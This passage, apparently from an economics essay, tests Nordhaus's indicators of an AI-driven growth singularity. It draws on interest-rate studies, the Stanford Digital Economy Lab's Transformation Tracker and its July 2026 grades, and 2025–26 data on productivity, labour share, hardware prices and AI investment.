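Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, and ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not living to enjoy one's savings. The term γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at one, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 20% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 21%. Fear that AI will cause human extinction also raises the rate, by increasing ρ, so a high rate alone wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

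Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found similar results using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They acknowledge that the link between yields and later growth is only a correlation and that its data points are not independent. The correlation also comes from economies growing at ordinary rates, so applying it to growth of 30% a year requires some trust in the theory.

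In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The first reading agrees with Nordhaus, although it rests on the opposite prediction about interest rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

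More recent evidence complicates this argument. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result remains statistically significant if any one release is excluded, but not if certain groups of two or three are.

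In the simplest model, lower yields mean investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to cut expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points across all 30 releases. They find this surprisingly large and consider other explanations. For example, AI might enrich people who save most of their gains, and their savings would push interest rates down even as growth rose.

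Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract for a related model by the economist Caleb Maresca. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return investors earn on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this model AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may consume less.

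Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), starts from the point that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. People who expect attractive new goods may want to save for them, and Andrews and Farboodi note that models with a growing variety of goods can produce flat or falling interest rates.

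Nordhaus may therefore have been right about safe interest rates for a reason he didn't give. Maresca's model doesn't support Nordhaus's claim about the return on capital, because shareholders in the model earn more than 20% a year. Until economists settle which effect is stronger, low bond yields can't count as evidence for or against an approaching singularity.

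## The indicators on current data, and the Stanford tracker of 2026

Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard", which needs fresher data than his 2021 article had. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a set of indicators based partly on his list and planned to update them every month. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Lab, built the set with the research manager Connacher Murphy and with Philip Trammell, who wrote the survey of growth models with Korinek. They first called it the Takeoff Tracker but had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July.

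By "transformation" they mean an economic change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster, and their main example is explosive growth driven by AI. Unlike Nordhaus, they set no threshold such as growth of 20% a year, and they don't estimate a date.

### From six indicators to twelve

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. The lab drops the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It drops the capital-output ratio because the ratio might rise early in a transformation but would probably fall later. It also leaves out productivity gains that the national accounts miss, because nobody publishes regular figures for them. The lab hopes to add these gains later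 from its GDP-B project, which estimates how much consumers benefit from goods, including free ones.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in benefits from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, or a little under 0.6% of GDP. If all of this has built up since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it has added a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

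The Lab splits information capital into three series. The first compares computers and similar equipment with all business equipment, the second compares software with software and research combined, and the third compares software and research with all business capital, including buildings. The Lab adds output growth, labour productivity, the ten-year real interest rate, energy consumption and electricity generation.

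The two remaining additions follow capital's share along whole supply chains. Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 for its owners and spends $50 on chips. The chipmaker pays $15 in wages and keeps $35 for its owners, and for simplicity it buys nothing. Capital then receives $55 of the $100 across the chain, compared with $20 at the server company alone. The Lab calls this share the "network-adjusted private capital share" and tracks it for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest value.

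If this share reached 100% in some industry, machines would make that industry's products, and everything that goes into them, without human labour. Nordhaus's explosion depends on capital producing more capital, which could start in one industry while the rest of the economy still employed many people. Capital's share of total income might barely rise when that happened.

### How the tracker grades an indicator

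The grading rule has five steps:

1. The Lab arranges each series so that a rise points towards transformation. It converts shares into logits, where the logit of a share s is the logarithm of s/(1 − s). A share can't exceed 100%, but a logit has no upper limit.
2. It fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the line tend to last.
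3. It uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories and fits a new trend to each, which allows for error in the original trend.
4. From each new fit it simulates values for the years after 2019. It centres them on the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat in that year.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the simulated values. A result at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory evidence". From the 80th percentile up to the 95th is "mild evidence", and the 95th or higher is "strong evidence". Anything else is neutral.

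Because of the fourth step, a long-standing upward trend can count as strong evidence even if it doesn't speed up. For example, suppose a capital share stood at 40% in 2010 and keeps rising by 0.47 points a year, the rate Nordhaus found for the whole economy since 2000. If the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points, and logits are ignored, the cut-off for strong evidence, the top grade, is about 43.3%. The share passes that level in 2017, so it would get the top grade as soon as the test period began in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

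The Lab chose this because it wants the persistence of a trend to count as evidence. Nordhaus's model gives some support for that. In his model, the logit of capital's share (the logarithm of the ratio of capital's share to labour's) rises in a straight line as long as effective capital per worker grows steadily. The early decades of a singularity would therefore look like an old trend continuing. But housing or measurement error could produce the same line, and the grade doesn't distinguish between these causes.

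The rule is stricter for series that were falling before 2019. They must climb back above their 2010 trend level before they can count as evidence.

### The readings of July 2026

The newest readings are from 1 July 2026, and the tracker's page still showed them in late August.

| Indicator | On Nordhaus's list? | Grade | What the series shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Yes | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
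| Software and research as a share of business capital | Yes | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Yes | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Yes | Mild | Recovering since the pandemic |
| Real interest rates | No | Mild | High, but not decisively so |
| Electricity generation | No | Mild | Growth slightly above average |
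| Output growth | No | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Yes | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | No | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital share along the electronics supply chain | No | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any industry | No | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
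| Energy consumption | No | Neutral | Growth near its average |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". In its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Lab graded two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral for May. The counts in the two versions differ because of the real interest rate, which the Lab had graded neutral in June. Its comment on the rate is the same in both versions, so the grade probably changed only because the rate crossed the 80th-percentile line.

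Six of the twelve indicators count as mild or strong evidence, and none as contradictory. If every series had fluctuated around its 2010 level, about a fifth of them, or two or three, would be in the top two grades. The chance of six or more would be about 2% if the indicators were independent. They aren't, since several measure closely related things, but luck is still a poor explanation. More likely, several of these series were rising well before 2020.

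Both strong grades went to series with long upward trends. The mild grade for information equipment is more interesting because that share fell from 2000 until 2015 and then rose. The Lab measures computers and related equipment as a share of business equipment alone, whereas Nordhaus used the whole capital stock and was surprised that they made up less of it in 2012 than in 1990. So far the Lab's share has only returned to its level in the early 2000s, and explosive growth did not follow then.

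The supply-chain measures count against the singularity hypothesis, even though they are graded neutral. If machines were starting to make machines with less and less human help, electronics would be an obvious place to see it, but capital's share there is flat or falling slightly.

### Productivity since 2025

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025. A few months later, the tracker he helped build graded productivity as neutral. The estimate and the grade are compatible, partly because 2.7% growth is good but not extraordinary.

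The first official figure was close to his. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.8% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. The August edition gives 2.5% over the same period for all businesses, including farms. It also compares the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024. By that measure, nonfarm growth was lower, at 2.1%, because productivity fell at the start of 2025.

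That 2.1% equals the average since 1947 and is faster than the 1.5% a year of 2007–19, so productivity growth has picked up. But for all businesses, it slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025. The tracker compares recent growth with a trend fitted to data starting around 1997, which include the internet boom, so it may grade a return to the post-war average no higher than neutral.

The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the Bureau's figures from November. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but quarterly rates vary widely, and growth over the full year was again 2.1%.

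In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far. They attribute most of the recent pickup to causes that were already at work before generative AI spread. AI adoption is growing quickly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They expect large and lasting effects on productivity later.

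### Pay and capital's share

Real wages should accelerate as a singularity approaches, but this test, one of two that Nordhaus dropped in 2017, is still negative. The Bureau's August release shows that real hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.6% in 2025, close to the 1.5% a year that Nordhaus found for 2000–13. They then fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Yearly growth was back to 1.0% by the third quarter, according to the Times of Oman.

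Labour's share of business output outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives the share for the whole economy, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income.

Record lows like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because a steadily falling share sets a new low almost every year. If capital now receives 47% of business income and its share rises by 0.42 percentage points a year, Nordhaus's rate for non-farm business since 2000, it will reach 80% in about 2105, close to the date he gave in 2015.

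Labour's share has recently fallen much faster than Nordhaus's trend, though. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from August, labour costs per unit of business output rose by 1.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the price of that output rose by 4.7%. Labour's share is the ratio of unit labour costs to price, so it fell by about 3%, or 1.7 percentage points. In Nordhaus's model, with effective capital per worker growing by 13% a year, a fall that large requires an elasticity of substitution above two.

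The other figures don't fit that explanation. In the model, an elasticity of two and a capital share of 40% give growth of about 5% a year in output per worker and about 2.6% in wages. In the same twelve months, actual productivity grew by 2.2% and real pay fell slightly. Prices rose faster than pay, which shifts income from workers to owners even when no machines replace workers, and the shift could reverse when pay catches up. The drop may also have been smaller than it looked in August. The August release put labour's share at 52.9% in the second quarter, but the Bureau must have revised that figure upwards, because a later figure of 53.0% was reported as a record low.

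### Computers become dearer

Nordhaus's other abandoned test was the price of capital goods relative to wages, which should fall at an increasing rate as a singularity approaches. The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026) describes a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Prices of video and information processing equipment fell by 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019, but by July 2026 they were up 12.2%. The study attributes the increase more to AI demand than to tariffs. Hourly pay, not adjusted for inflation, rose by only 3.7% in the year to the second quarter, so this equipment became more expensive relative to labour.

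U.S. computer and peripheral prices were still rising in autumn, at an annualized rate of 25% over the three months to October (EconoTimes, *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace*, 2026). Both sets of figures seem to describe consumer prices, and they cover only a small part of the capital that Nordhaus measured. Businesses face the same shortage, however. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the prices of some memory chips will have risen by as much as 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026.

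Higher hardware prices also make the tracker's readings harder to interpret. The Lab measures information equipment at current cost, so it values old machines at today's prices. A chip shortage can therefore raise computers' share of the capital stock even if nobody installs more computers. In Nordhaus's model, information capital's share rises because it gets cheaper. If the share rises along with prices instead, that suggests firms can't easily replace computers with anything else, at least for now.

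On the other hand, hardware prices leave out improvements in software. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a task needs a third as much computation as it did a year earlier, so it gets cheaper even if the price of computing doubles. The price test could therefore be missing the fastest part of the fall in costs.

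### Investment without much extra growth

Companies are buying more information capital. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports official annualized figures for the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4%, investment in software by 9.6%, and business investment as a whole by 12.7%, its fastest growth since 2020.

GDP grew by 3.4%, which Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) compares with an average of 3.1% since 1947. The article also explains that the United States imports much of its computing equipment. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that, in the revised data, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

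Imports weaken a test for a singularity that relies on one country's accounts. Nordhaus's model has a single economy that makes its own capital goods. If American firms order chips from abroad, production jumps first in the countries that make them, and US output rises only once the chips are in use at home.

In June 2026 Wachter and Wachter used technology firms' investment, $380 billion in 2025, to infer the productivity boom those firms expected. Spending has kept growing, and Rugaber reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone were expected to invest $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres.

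A rough calculation shows how large a boom would justify this spending. If the equipment loses a fifth of its value every year and investors want a return of 10%, a year's spending of $720 billion has to bring in about $216 billion annually, or 0.7% of US GDP. Five years of such spending would leave about $2.4 trillion of equipment after wear, which would have to earn a little over 2% of GDP a year. The public could gain far more than the investors, but the spending would make sense even if growth stayed far below 20% a year.

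### Fast progress in a small part of the economy

AI has advanced much faster than any of these figures. Carollo and colleagues write that by 2026, models were completing longer and longer programming tasks and speeding up AI research. As an example of AI speeding up research, they cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

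The Lab's payroll data show how a national average can hide a sharp change within one group. The data cover 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Since then, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. But this age group made up only 7.4% of the workers, and across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year even in the most exposed occupations. Economists disagree about the cause of the decline among young workers. The Lab cites work by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

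Nordhaus's point about weighting computing by its economic importance also applies to AI. If AI accounts for 0.5% of national income and triples in efficiency every year, the improvement adds only about half a percentage point to annual growth in his equation. Ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide an effect that small.

The effect would stay small only if AI's share of income stayed small. With the same yearly tripling and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between AI and everything else, AI's share would reach 5% after about eleven years and add more than five percentage points to growth. If the elasticity were 0.8, the share would halve every two and a half years.
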